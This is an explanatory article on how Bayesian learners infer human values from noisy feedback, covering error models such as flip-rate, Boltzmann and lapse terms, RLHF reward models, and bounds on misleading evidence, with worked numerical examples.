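# How Bayesian learners handle noisy or mistaken human feedback about values

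## How does a Bayesian learner infer values from feedback?

Bayesian value learning builds AI systems that infer what a person wants from the person's feedback. Researchers took up the approach because nobody has found a reliable way to write down in advance everything a person cares about. The system, or learner, starts with several hypotheses about what the person values and a probability for each. The person, or teacher, approves an answer, picks the better of two, or corrects a mistake. The learner then shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which that feedback was more likely. Teachers sometimes misread, get tired or click the wrong button, so the learner also needs an assumption about how feedback goes wrong.

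Suppose an assistant has to infer whether its user wants short or thorough answers. Each possibility is a value hypothesis, and the probabilities the assistant starts with are its prior. Three in four of its earlier users wanted thorough answers, so its prior is 0.75 for "thorough" and 0.25 for "short". The assistant shows the user two drafts, and the user picks the shorter one.

How much this pick should count depends on its likelihood, meaning its probability under each hypothesis. Say that a user who wants short answers picks the shorter draft nine times in ten, and a user who wants thorough answers does so one time in ten. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for "short" and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for "thorough". Dividing each by their sum, 0.3, gives the posterior: 0.75 for "short" and 0.25 for "thorough". This is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and a piece of feedback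 y,

P(h | y) = P(y | h) × P(h) / P(y)

where P(y) is the sum of P(y | h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses.

### Odds and log-odds

When the learner compares two hypotheses, P(y) cancels and the rule gets simpler:

P(short | y) / P(thorough | y) = [P(short) / P(thorough)] × [P(y | short) / P(y | thorough)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the feedback is under one hypothesis than under the other. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 3 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1. A second pick of a shorter draft multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%.

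Multiplying like this is valid only if the two picks are independent given the user's values. If the page froze and the user clicked the same draft twice, the second click just repeats the first and should not be counted.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The assistant starts at ln(1/3) = −1.10, where zero would mean even odds. Each pick of the shorter draft adds ln 9 = 2.20, and each pick of the longer draft subtracts 2.20. After two picks of the shorter draft, the total is 3.30. The order of the picks makes no difference.

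A textbook chapter, *Learning as conditional inference*, illustrates how such sums build up with a coin that is either fair or a trick coin landing heads 95% of the time. The prior probability of a trick is one in a thousand, and each head multiplies the odds of a trick by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After five heads in a row the odds are about 1 to 40, after ten they are roughly 3 to 5, and after fifteen they are 15 to 1. In log-odds, the learner starts at −6.9 and gains 0.64 per head, so the strong prior against a trick only delays the conclusion until the eleventh head, when the log-odds cross zero.

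### Three error models

The nine-in-ten and one-in-ten figures above came from an error model, which is the learner's assumption about how feedback, including mistaken feedback, depends on the teacher's values. Most work on learning from feedback uses one of three error models.

The infallible teacher never errs:

P(y | h) = 1 if y is the answer that h implies, and 0 otherwise.

Learning then becomes a process of elimination. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies a procedure in which the learner always asks the question that divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly, then discards every hypothesis inconsistent with the answer. If each question halves the pool, twenty answers are enough to find one hypothesis among a million. The model also simplifies analysis, because it turns every choice into an inequality that the right hypothesis must satisfy. *Multi-Modal,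 Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason to compare kinds of feedback.

A learner that uses the infallible model cannot recover from a single mistaken click. Suppose the user wants short answers but accidentally clicks the longer draft on a question about a drug dose. Under the model, this click has probability 0 if the user wants short answers, so the posterior for "short" is 0.25 × 0 = 0. Every later update multiplies that zero, so the true hypothesis stays at zero even if the user picks the shorter draft a thousand times afterwards. In log-odds, the learner has added minus infinity, which no finite amount of later evidence can offset.

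The learner's other hypotheses determine where the probability goes instead. If the only hypotheses are "short" and "thorough", the user's next pick of a shorter draft eliminates "thorough" as well, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A richer set of hypotheses can make things worse, because it may contain one like "short answers, except on medical questions", which fits both the slip and every correct choice on other subjects. A single mistaken click can then leave the learner certain of a value that the user never held.

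An error model avoids this if it gives every possible answer at least some probability. The simplest one that does so is the flip-rate teacher, who gives the opposite of the right answer with probability ε, whatever the question:

P(y | h) = 1 − ε if y is the answer that h implies, and ε otherwise.

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) describes this kind of set-up as a noisy channel. The person's values fix a true response to each question, and the learner sees only a signal that may differ from it. When two hypotheses imply different answers, each piece of feedback moves the log-odds between them by ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. The shift is 4.60 at a flip rate of 1%, 2.20 at 10%, and zero at 50%, where the feedback is random. Nowak uses the same update in a noise-tolerant version of the search. Hypotheses that disagree with an answer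 lose weight but are not eliminated.

A constant flip rate is still an odd picture of a person. Someone choosing between a two-line answer and a two-page one will rarely get it wrong, while someone choosing between 180 words and 200 words may pick either. The Boltzmann-rational teacher captures this. Each value hypothesis now supplies a reward R, a number for how good each option is, and the teacher prefers option i to option j with probability

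P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(i) − R(j))))

The parameter β measures how consistently the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance of picking the better option approaches 100% whenever the two rewards differ. With β = 2 and a reward gap of 1, the teacher picks the better option 88% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, that falls to 55%.

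If one hypothesis puts i ahead of j by an amount d, and its rival puts j ahead by the same amount, then a pick of i adds βd to the log-odds in favor of the first hypothesis. The learner therefore updates more when the drafts differ more in value, and hardly at all when they are nearly equal. (The next section works out how far one mistaken choice can move the learner.) On any single question the Boltzmann teacher behaves like a flip-rate teacher with ε = 1/(1 + exp(βd)), so the two models differ in that ε now depends on d.

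Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula by imagining a person who settles for choices that are good enough on average. Among all the patterns of choice that reach a given average quality, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. This is a reason to start with the formula rather than another curve with the same general shape, but it is not evidence that people actually choose this way.

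The same paper extends the model beyond comparisons. The learner has to identify what the person could have done instead, and what each of those options would have meant for its own behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the learner treats the act as a comparison between stopping there and carrying on as planned. It treats approval similarly, as a comparison between what it did and what the person expected. The learner can therefore use approvals, corrections and interruptions to update a single posterior.

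Under the Boltzmann model, even mistakes carry some information. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a perfectly consistent teacher reveals which of two options is better but not by how much. If a teacher with β = 1 picks A over B four times in five, the learner can infer that A's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. This inference requires the right β, which the paper assumes the learner knows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

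### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

An assistant's log shows that its user chose the shorter of two drafts 75 times out of 100. Perhaps the user wants short answers and chooses by mistake one time in four. The user may instead read only half of the pairs and click the left-hand draft on the rest, which would produce about the same count if the assistant places the drafts at random. Four people might share the account, one of whom wants thorough answers. Or the user might have made no mistakes and want more detail on medical questions, which were a quarter of those asked. The learner should respond differently to each case, but it cannot tell them apart from the total alone.

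Slips of the first kind are random errors, which occur independently from one piece of feedback to the next. Nowak also assumes that errors are independent, even when the same question is repeated, so asking several times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate. If each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five less than 1%.

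A habit of clicking the option on the left is a systematic error, a mistake that recurs predictably in the same kind of case. A person shown the same pair in the same positions ten times may make the same wrong click ten times. A learner that expects only independent mistakes will count those clicks as ten separate pieces of evidence and grow more confident with each one.

None of the feedback from the shared account is mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives nearly the same case, in which one user prefers a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. A learner that assumes a single set of values behind the account will treat the fourth person's sincere choices as mistakes.

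Labeling errors and real disagreement are easier to define than to tell apart in practice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts a label as an error when it contradicts itself, as when the chosen response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one. It treats differences over how much better the chosen response is as real disagreement. Fewer than one in a thousand of its samples were contradictory. But this test misses consistent mistakes, such as when a rater misreads both responses and grades them to match that misreading.

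In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which disagreement is mostly random error, so pooling answers recovers the signal. Raters must understand the question in the same way, hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They accept that many judgements of clear differences in quality plausibly meet these conditions, but doubt that value-laden judgements do. In their example, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters can be perfectly consistent, so asking them again would not reveal that they may disagree about the meaning of the word rather than about values.

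### Feedback for language models

The best-known use of such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape how language models respond. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preferences, usually by showing raters two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these preferences to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Some raters mark their preference on a scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better", though developers often reduce this to a plain choice before training. Developers of chat products also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down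 clicks from users.

The usual reward model rests on the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, which this literature calls the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

−ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) )

A standard reward model learns one set of scores and has no posterior over the alternatives, unlike the learner in the short-or-thorough example. Jeon and colleagues explain that many methods compute only the best-fitting reward because full Bayesian inference over rewards is often intractable.

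Developers also use AI systems as raters, which changes the mix of errors. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise (random error) and low bias (systematic error), while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Human data still contains some bias, however. Lambert lists biases that raters pass on to models, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. Hiring more raters does not remove a bias that most of them share.

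## How far does one mistaken piece of feedback move the learner?

Suppose the user from the last section, who wants short answers, clicks the longer draft by mistake. The assistant assumes a flip rate of 10%, so the click multiplies the odds against the truth by 9. The effect on the assistant's belief depends on how sure it was beforehand.

| Belief in the truth before the mistake | After it, if ε = 0.1 | After it, if ε = 0.3 |
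|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 75% | 25% | 56% |
| 90% | 50% | 79% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% |

At a flip rate of 10%, the log-odds fall by 2.20 in every row. The drop in percentage points is largest for a learner that starts at 75%, and it shrinks as the learner gets closer to certainty. At a flip rate of 30%, each label changes the odds by a factor of only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A mistaken label therefore moves a learner less if it expects more mistakes, but so does a correct one. One correct label moves a learner from 50% to 70% if it assumes a 30% flip rate, and from 50% to 90% if it assumes 10%.

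One later correct label undoes the mistake exactly, because it shifts the odds by the same factor in the opposite direction. But without the mistake the learner would have had two correct labels instead of one correct and one mistaken, so it needs two more correct labels to reach the odds it would have had.

For a later correct answer to cancel a mistaken one, its question must also separate the same hypotheses. Suppose the assistant gives 80% to "short", 10% to "thorough" and 10% to "short, except on medical questions", and the user mistakenly picks the longer draft on a medical question. "Short", the true hypothesis, falls to 31%, and the other two rise to 35% each. If the user then correctly picks a shorter draft on a cooking question, "thorough" drops to 6%, but "short, except on medical questions" rises to 50% and remains ahead of "short". Both of these hypotheses predicted the cooking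 answer, so only a correct answer to another medical question can reverse their order.

### Only the margin counts

Suppose that a labels agree with a hypothesis and b labels disagree with it. With a constant flip rate and independent errors, their probability is (1 − ε)^a × ε^b if the hypothesis is true, and ε^a × (1 − ε)^b if its only rival is true. Dividing one by the other leaves ((1 − ε)/ε)^(a − b), so the totals drop out and only the difference Δ = a − b remains. If the learner started at even odds, its belief in the hypothesis is

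P = (1 − ε)^Δ / ((1 − ε)^Δ + ε^Δ)

Suppose a learner starts with even odds between two answers and assumes that 10% of labels are flipped. It will be 90% confident in an answer that leads by one label and 98.8% confident in one that leads by two. If it assumes that 30% are flipped, its confidence will be 70% and 84%.

The formula goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who applied it to juries in the eighteenth century. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, extends it to any prior and shows that a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 gives stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous jury of 12, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. This seems wrong mainly because such a close split suggests that the jurors are barely more reliable than chance, while the formula takes their reliability as given. List also tabulates the margin needed to overcome a skeptical prior.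 To raise the probability of a hypothesis from one in a thousand to 99%, a learner needs a margin of 6 labels if the flip rate is 10%, and 29 if it is 40%.

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses the same formula in a program called Advise, which plays small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A teacher can label each move "right" or "wrong". For every move in every situation, Advise subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get Δ, then computes the probability that the move is the best one. It multiplies this probability by what it has learned from the game's points. The teacher was a script programmed with the best moves, so the researchers could set its error rate exactly.

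The researchers compared Advise with three methods that first convert each label into a reward. On their scale, 0 is the score of a learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible reward. When the teacher was always right, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and the other methods scored between 0.34 and 0.58. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, a label should have multiplied the odds by about 1.2, and Advise scored about the same as the learner without feedback (−0.01). The other three scored worse, from −0.33 down to −2.87. The researchers had tuned these methods for a perfect teacher, and they acknowledge that other settings might have helped. But these methods would need retuning for each new teacher and game, whereas Advise needs only an estimate of ε.

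Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise wrong estimates of the teacher's accuracy. When the teacher was right 80% of the time, assuming 55% lost nearly all the benefit of the feedback. Assuming 100% made Advise learn faster than assuming the correct 80%. That result is surprising, given how a single mistake affected the infallible-teacher model in the last section. Advise differs because its formula cancels opposing labels before applying ε. Setting ε to zero therefore turns it into a majority vote, which is usually right when 80% of the labels are. The researchers warn that overestimating the teacher's accuracy can still leave the learner with a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare.

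The margin of approvals over rejections is enough to judge an answer only if the teacher errs equally often in both directions, and many teachers do not. Suppose a teacher approves 30% of bad answers but rejects only 5% of good ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, while a rejection divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14. One approval and one rejection together cut the odds to less than a quarter of their previous value. List proves that with such a teacher, a fixed margin of approvals becomes worthless as the number of labels grows. Ten approvals and no rejections are strong evidence that the answer is good, but 110 approvals and 100 rejections are overwhelming evidence that it is bad.

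### Explaining a label away

A label that contradicts what the learner believes may mean that the belief is wrong or that the teacher slipped. When there are only two hypotheses, a click on the longer draft is a slip if and only if the user wants short answers. The learner therefore doesn't need to calculate the probability of a slip separately, because it equals the probability, after updating on the click, that the user wants short answers.

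If the assistant was 99% sure of "short" before the click, it is 92% sure afterwards, so it is also 92% sure that the click was a slip. Only one click in ten is a slip overall, but this one conflicts with a lot of earlier evidence. If the assistant had started at 50%, the probability of a slip would have stayed at 10%. With more than two hypotheses, the probability of a slip is the total probability the assistant still gives to the hypotheses that the label contradicts.

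This is an example of explaining away, in which evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. It also works in the other direction, when the learner learns about the click itself. In one example, all of the user's mistakes come from looking away on one question in five and clicking at random. Half of those random clicks are wrong, so the flip rate is 10%. If the assistant is 90% sure of "short" and the user picks the longer draft, its belief in "short" falls to 50%, and the probability that the user was looking away rises from 20% to 56%. If the assistant then learns from the log that the user clicked before the drafts had loaded, the click is no evidence about the user's values, and belief in "short" returns to 90%.

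In the forum post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell apply this reasoning to how people learn about their own values. They suggest that people treat feelings of pleasure and disgust as evidence about what they value. In their example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys it. The person then hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of the dish. After realizing that a built-in aversion to eating insects would have produced the disgust regardless of how good the dish was, the person partly restores their earlier opinion.

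The reversal is only partial because the disgust still carries a little information. If nine in ten people who would value the dish feel disgust, and so does everyone who would not, then disgust raises the odds that a person would not value it by a factor of 10/9. The example also assumes that the aversion is separate from the person's values. Somebody who thinks that not eating insects is one of those values has nothing to explain away, and probability theory cannot settle which view is right.

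A Bayesian learner still updates on a label that it explains away as a probable slip. If it assigns 99% probability to a falsehood, it treats the first correct label as a probable slip, but still shifts its log-odds by 2.20 toward the truth. After three correct labels, it favors the truth. A learner that starts at the same 99% but deletes any label that is more likely than not to be a slip deletes the first correct label, stays at 99%, and so deletes every later correct label too.

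### Slips on obvious questions

With a constant flip rate, a mistaken answer shifts the odds by the same factor on every question where the two hypotheses favor different drafts. Under the Boltzmann model, the shift depends on how strongly they favor them. If each hypothesis scores its preferred draft higher by d, a wrong pick multiplies the odds against the truth by exp(βd). With β = 2 and a gap of 0.1, that factor is only about 1.2, so the mistake has little effect on the learner.

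However, the factor has no upper limit. At a gap of 5 it is about 22,000, and one slip cuts the learner's belief in the truth from 99% to 0.4%. People sometimes hit the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, but the Boltzmann formula treats such a slip as almost impossible, so the learner concludes that it was wrong about the values.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this when they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that a rater's chance of error does not shrink to zero as the difference between the clips becomes extreme. With a lapse probability α, the chance of picking option i becomes

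P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−β(R(i) − R(j))))

Every answer now has a probability of at least α/2 and at most 1 − α/2. One label can therefore change the odds by at most a factor of (1 − α/2)/(α/2), which is 0.95/0.05 = 19 when α is 10%. The table shows the learner's belief in the truth after one mistaken label, starting from 99% with β = 2.

| Gap in value (d) | Flip rate of 10% | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with a 10% lapse |
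|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| 3 | 92% | 20% | 85% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.4% | 84% |

The cap applies to correct labels too, so the learner needs more of them. Raising a probability from one in a thousand to 99% takes two comparisons with a gap of 5 under the plain Boltzmann model, and four with the lapse. Two extra comparisons seem worthwhile to limit the effect of a misclick.

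*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a fixed error probability as an alternative to adjusting β. The two are poor substitutes for each other. To bring the factor at a gap of 5 down to 19 without a lapse, the learner would have to lower β from 2 to about 0.6. A comparison with a gap of 1 would then move the odds by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 5.4 with the lapse. The learner would lose good evidence on ordinary questions to limit the effect of mistakes on obvious ones, and a mistake at a gap of 10 would still move the odds by a factor of much more than 19. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also applies the lapse formula to choices that language models make, treating a share of them as coin flips.

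A model of feedback can limit the effect of a mistaken complaint without limiting the effect of a mistaken approval. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) models a trainer who sometimes approves actions that are merely close to the best one. The chance of approval falls along a bell curve as the action gets further from the trainer's favorite. The model includes a small constant, 0.01, so that even the favorite action can draw a complaint, which means that one complaint can move the odds against an action being the favorite by a factor of at most 100. The chance of approval has no such minimum, so the effect of a mistaken approval has no limit. The logarithm of the factor grows with the square of the distance, and at five standard deviations the factor is more than 200,000.

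Standard reward models usually have no lapse term, and neither do language model rankings that use the same Bradley–Terry formula. During fitting, each label pulls on the scores with a strength of one minus the probability that the current scores gave it. A label they made 95% likely pulls with a strength of 0.05, and one they made 5% likely pulls with 0.95. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. This was a worst-case search, however, and rankings are most fragile when the top scores are close.

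Extreme labels can affect comparisons that nobody made. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula becomes very sensitive to small changes when preferences are nearly certain. If A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 1% of the time, the formula implies that A beats B 50% of the time. If A instead beats C 99.9% of the time, the formula implies that A beats B 91% of the time.

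A lapse term caps an upset's effect on the odds and also reduces its pull on the scores. A label that the scores gave a probability of one in 22,000 pulls with a strength of almost 1 in an ordinary fit, but less than 0.001 when α is 10%. Statisticians call an influence that fades in this way redescending. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, lacks this property, and proposes a version that has it. The drawback is that if the scores are badly wrong to begin with, correct labels that contradict them will also have little pull.

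### Corrections from a fallible teacher

When feedback comes as spoken corrections, the learner also has to work out what the teacher is correcting. In *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2021) studied this with a simulated agent that stacks ten colored blocks into a tower. The agent knows neither the color words nor the rules the tower must obey, such as "every red block must be on a blue block". When it breaks a rule, a simulated teacher objects with something like "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks". That correction could also mean that every blue block must have a red one on it, so the agent has to infer the rule and the colors together. If the teacher says nothing, the agent assumes its last move was fine.

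A teacher may let an error pass, or may object when the latest move was fine, as people do when they notice an earlier error late. Appelgren and Lascarides therefore have the agent treat both objections and silence as uncertain evidence about whether the latest move was wrong. If the teacher misses 10% of errors and objects to 5% of good moves, an objection multiplies the odds that the move was wrong by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and silence multiplies the odds that it was right by 0.95/0.1 = 9.5.

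Allowing for the teacher's mistakes made exact inference impractical. When the agent assumed an infallible teacher, most combinations of rules and colors soon had zero probability and could be dropped, but far fewer did once mistakes were possible. The agent therefore kept only the most probable combinations at each step. This brings back some of the risk of assuming an infallible teacher, because a true combination dropped after a few mistakes may not return.

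The researchers compared this agent with a baseline that assumed a perfect teacher. When the baseline met a contradiction, it ignored everything the teacher had said about the current tower and moved on. Each agent faced 50 tasks with different rules and built 50 towers per task, starting afresh with each task. The researchers counted the moves that left the agent unable to finish the tower correctly without removing blocks.

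In one set of trials, the teacher overlooked only indirect errors, such as using up a blue block that a red one would need later. The share it missed ranged from 0% to 100%. Both agents made more mistakes than with a perfect teacher, but the baseline did as well as the agent that allowed for teacher errors. The teacher's objections were all still correct, so no false corrections misled the baseline.

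In the other set, the teacher both missed direct errors and objected to good moves, at rates of up to 25%. Here the baseline did much worse. It was still making more mistakes at the end of training, and in a significant number of tasks it never learned the rules and moved almost at random. The agent that allowed for errors avoided these failures, and its results varied much less. However, the researchers had told it the exact error rates, which no learner would know with a human teacher.

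## Why can belief in a false signal rise before it falls?

A learner that knows its teacher's exact error rate can still believe something false for a while. Suppose a user wants short answers and picks the right draft 80% of the time. The assistant correctly assumes that 20% of picks are mistakes, so each pick changes its odds by a factor of 4. It starts at even odds between "short" and "thorough". By bad luck, the user's first two picks are mistakes and the next four are correct. The assistant's belief in "thorough" goes from 50% to 80% to 94%, then back down through 80%, 50% and 20% to 6%.

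The assistant has reasoned correctly throughout. If half of all users want thorough answers, then 16 in every 17 users who choose the longer draft in their first two picks do want them, but this user is one of the few who don't.

Belief in a false hypothesis can also rise when the teacher makes no mistakes. This happens when a partly right hypothesis becomes more probable than a worse one before the true hypothesis becomes as probable as either.

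### An unlucky run of labels

Each correct label moves the assistant's log-odds 1.39 (ln 4) toward the truth, and each mistake moves them the same distance away. The assistant's belief therefore follows a random walk, a path in which the direction of each step depends on chance. Correct labels are four times as common as mistakes, so the walk drifts toward the truth by an average of 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 per label.

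This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P gives the probability of each label under the true hypothesis and Q gives it under a false one, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over the possible labels. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the assistant gains 0.83 nats per label. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if both hypotheses give every label the same probability. If the error model is right, the truth therefore gains on average from any question on which the two hypotheses make different predictions.

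Early on, chance can outweigh this drift. The standard deviation of a single step is 1.11 nats, larger than the average gain of 0.83. But the drift grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. After 25 labels, the evidence favors the truth by 20.8 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The chance that mistakes outnumber correct labels is 20% after one label, 10% after three, 1.2% after eleven and 0.1% after 21. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, writes that a lasting departure from the long-run trend takes "a run of bad luck amounting almost to a conspiracy".

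### How often do labels mislead the learner?

The statistician Richard Royall called evidence misleading when it favors a false hypothesis over the true one by at least some chosen factor k. Rohde (2014), in *Pure Likelihood Methods*, sets out Royall's account and gives an upper limit of 1/k on the probability that the evidence ever favors the false hypothesis by that much. This limit holds however many labels the learner collects.

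To see why, let L be the likelihood ratio in favor of "thorough" after all the labels so far. It starts at 1, and each mistake multiplies it by 4 while each correct label divides it by 4. If the user really wants short answers, the average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. The same holds for any pair of hypotheses, because

Σ P(y) × Q(y)/P(y) = Σ Q(y) = 1

So the expected value of L after the next label equals its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) uses this one-line proof for likelihood ratios, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same argument for posterior odds.

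L stays at 1 on average, even though its logarithm falls by an average of 0.83 with each label. This happens because a few learners see long runs of mistakes and end up with enormous values of L, which raise the average. A typical learner, with eight correct labels out of ten, has an L of 1/4,096.

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville showed that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative can't reach high values often. Suppose that a share p of learners eventually see L reach k, and that each of them stops taking labels at that moment. The average of L over all learners still can't exceed 1. The learners who stopped contribute at least p × k to this average, and the others contribute at least zero. So p × k is at most 1, which gives Ville's inequality:

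P(L ever reaches k) ≤ 1/k

From even odds, the assistant reaches 94% belief in "thorough" when L is 16, so the chance of ever getting there is at most 1/16. In this example, the chance is exactly 1/16. L reaches 16 when mistakes outnumber correct labels by two. Let q be the chance that mistakes ever outnumber correct labels by one. Either the first label is a mistake, or it is correct and the mistakes must then gain two labels, one at a time. This gives q = 0.2 + 0.8q², which has the solutions 1/4 and 1. Correct labels are more likely than mistakes, which rules out 1. To lead by two, the mistakes must gain one label twice, so the chance is (1/4)² = 1/16.

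The risk of becoming confident in the falsehood is concentrated early. Of the 6.25% of learners that ever reach 94% belief in it, nearly two-thirds do so as soon as they have seen two labels. Only about one in a thousand of all learners first reaches that level after the tenth label.

de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, work out where the gap comes from when the true probability is lower than 1/k. One cause is overshoot, in which L jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. The assistant's L moves in factors of 4, so it can land exactly on 16. To reach 95% belief in "thorough", it needs an L of at least 19, and the first value above that is 64. The chance of ever reaching 95% is therefore only 1/64, or 1.6%, while Ville's limit is 1/19, or 5.3%.

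Writers disagree about how close the limit usually is. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it as "quite tight" in practice, while Rohde calls it "far too conservative" in many circumstances. The difference depends largely on when one checks the evidence. Rohde calculates that, for measurements with bell-curve errors and a sample size fixed in advance, the chance of misleading evidence with k = 16 is at most 0.9%. The gap is similar for the assistant. After exactly ten labels, only 0.6% of learners have odds of 16 to 1 or more against the truth, although 6.1% had such odds at some point along the way. The larger figure applies to a learner that acts as soon as it reaches those odds.

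For a fixed number of labels, strongly misleading evidence is most likely when the teacher is moderately unreliable. After ten labels, the chance that the labels produce odds of at least 16 to 1 against the truth is about 0.01% at a flip rate of 10% and 1.1% at 30%. At 45% it is zero, because each label is such weak evidence that even ten mistakes in a row would move the odds by a factor of less than 8.

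If the learner keeps asking, a noisier teacher makes false beliefs last longer but not much more common. At a flip rate of 40%, each label changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so wrong labels must outnumber correct ones by seven before the learner is more than 94% confident in a false belief. The chance that this ever happens is 5.9%, slightly lower than at a flip rate of 20%. But the average drift back toward the truth is only 0.08 nats per label, so returning to even odds takes 35 labels on average, compared with between three and four at a flip rate of 20%.

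The limit can also take the learner's prior into account. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, gives a version of a result from 1963:

P(belief in the truth ever falls to p or below) ≤ p/(1 − p) × (prior odds in favor of the false hypotheses)

If "short" is true and the assistant starts with 75% belief in it, the chance that this belief ever falls below 6% is at most about 2%. If the assistant starts with ten equally likely hypotheses, the chance that its belief in the true one ever falls below 1% is at most 9%.

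This law holds under any rule for when to stop asking. Suppose someone wants the assistant to believe "thorough", which is false, and keeps collecting honest labels until it does. If the assistant starts at even odds, that person has at most a 1 in 16 chance of ever raising its belief to 94%, and will otherwise keep asking forever. Fowlie points out that p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, lack this protection. An experimenter who keeps sampling will eventually get a p-value as small as desired, even if there is no real effect.

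### A half-right hypothesis

Now suppose the user wants plain language, and the assistant shows pairs of drafts in which one is much plainer and slightly shorter than the other. The assistant considers three hypotheses, giving 90% probability to "no preference", 9% to "short answers" and 1% to "plain language".

A user with no preference would pick the plainer draft half the time. Under the Boltzmann model, a user who wants short answers would pick it, say, 70% of the time, because it is only slightly shorter than the other draft. A user who wants plain language would pick it 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if the user picks the plainer draft every time.

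| Picks so far | No preference | Short answers | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 67% | 26% | 8% |
| 8 | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| 12 | 5% | 29% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

Belief in "short answers" more than quadruples and then collapses, even though the user makes no mistakes. Every pick favors "plain language" over "short answers" by a factor of 9/7. "Short answers" still rises at first because nearly all of the probability starts on "no preference", which predicts the picks even less well.

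A hypothesis gains probability whenever its likelihood is above the average across all hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Before the first pick, this average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.522. "Short answers" has a likelihood of 0.7, so its probability grows by a factor of 0.7/0.522, from 9% to 12%. After eight picks, the average has risen to 0.712, and 0.7 is slightly below it. The ninth pick therefore lowers the probability of "short answers", even though it is the same kind of evidence as the first eight.

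Shalizi shows that this rule has the same form as the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Hypotheses correspond to types in a population, and likelihood corresponds to fitness. A type that is fitter than most of the population spreads at first, but declines once still fitter types become common. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) makes the same link in continuous time, where the logarithm of a hypothesis's probability grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness.

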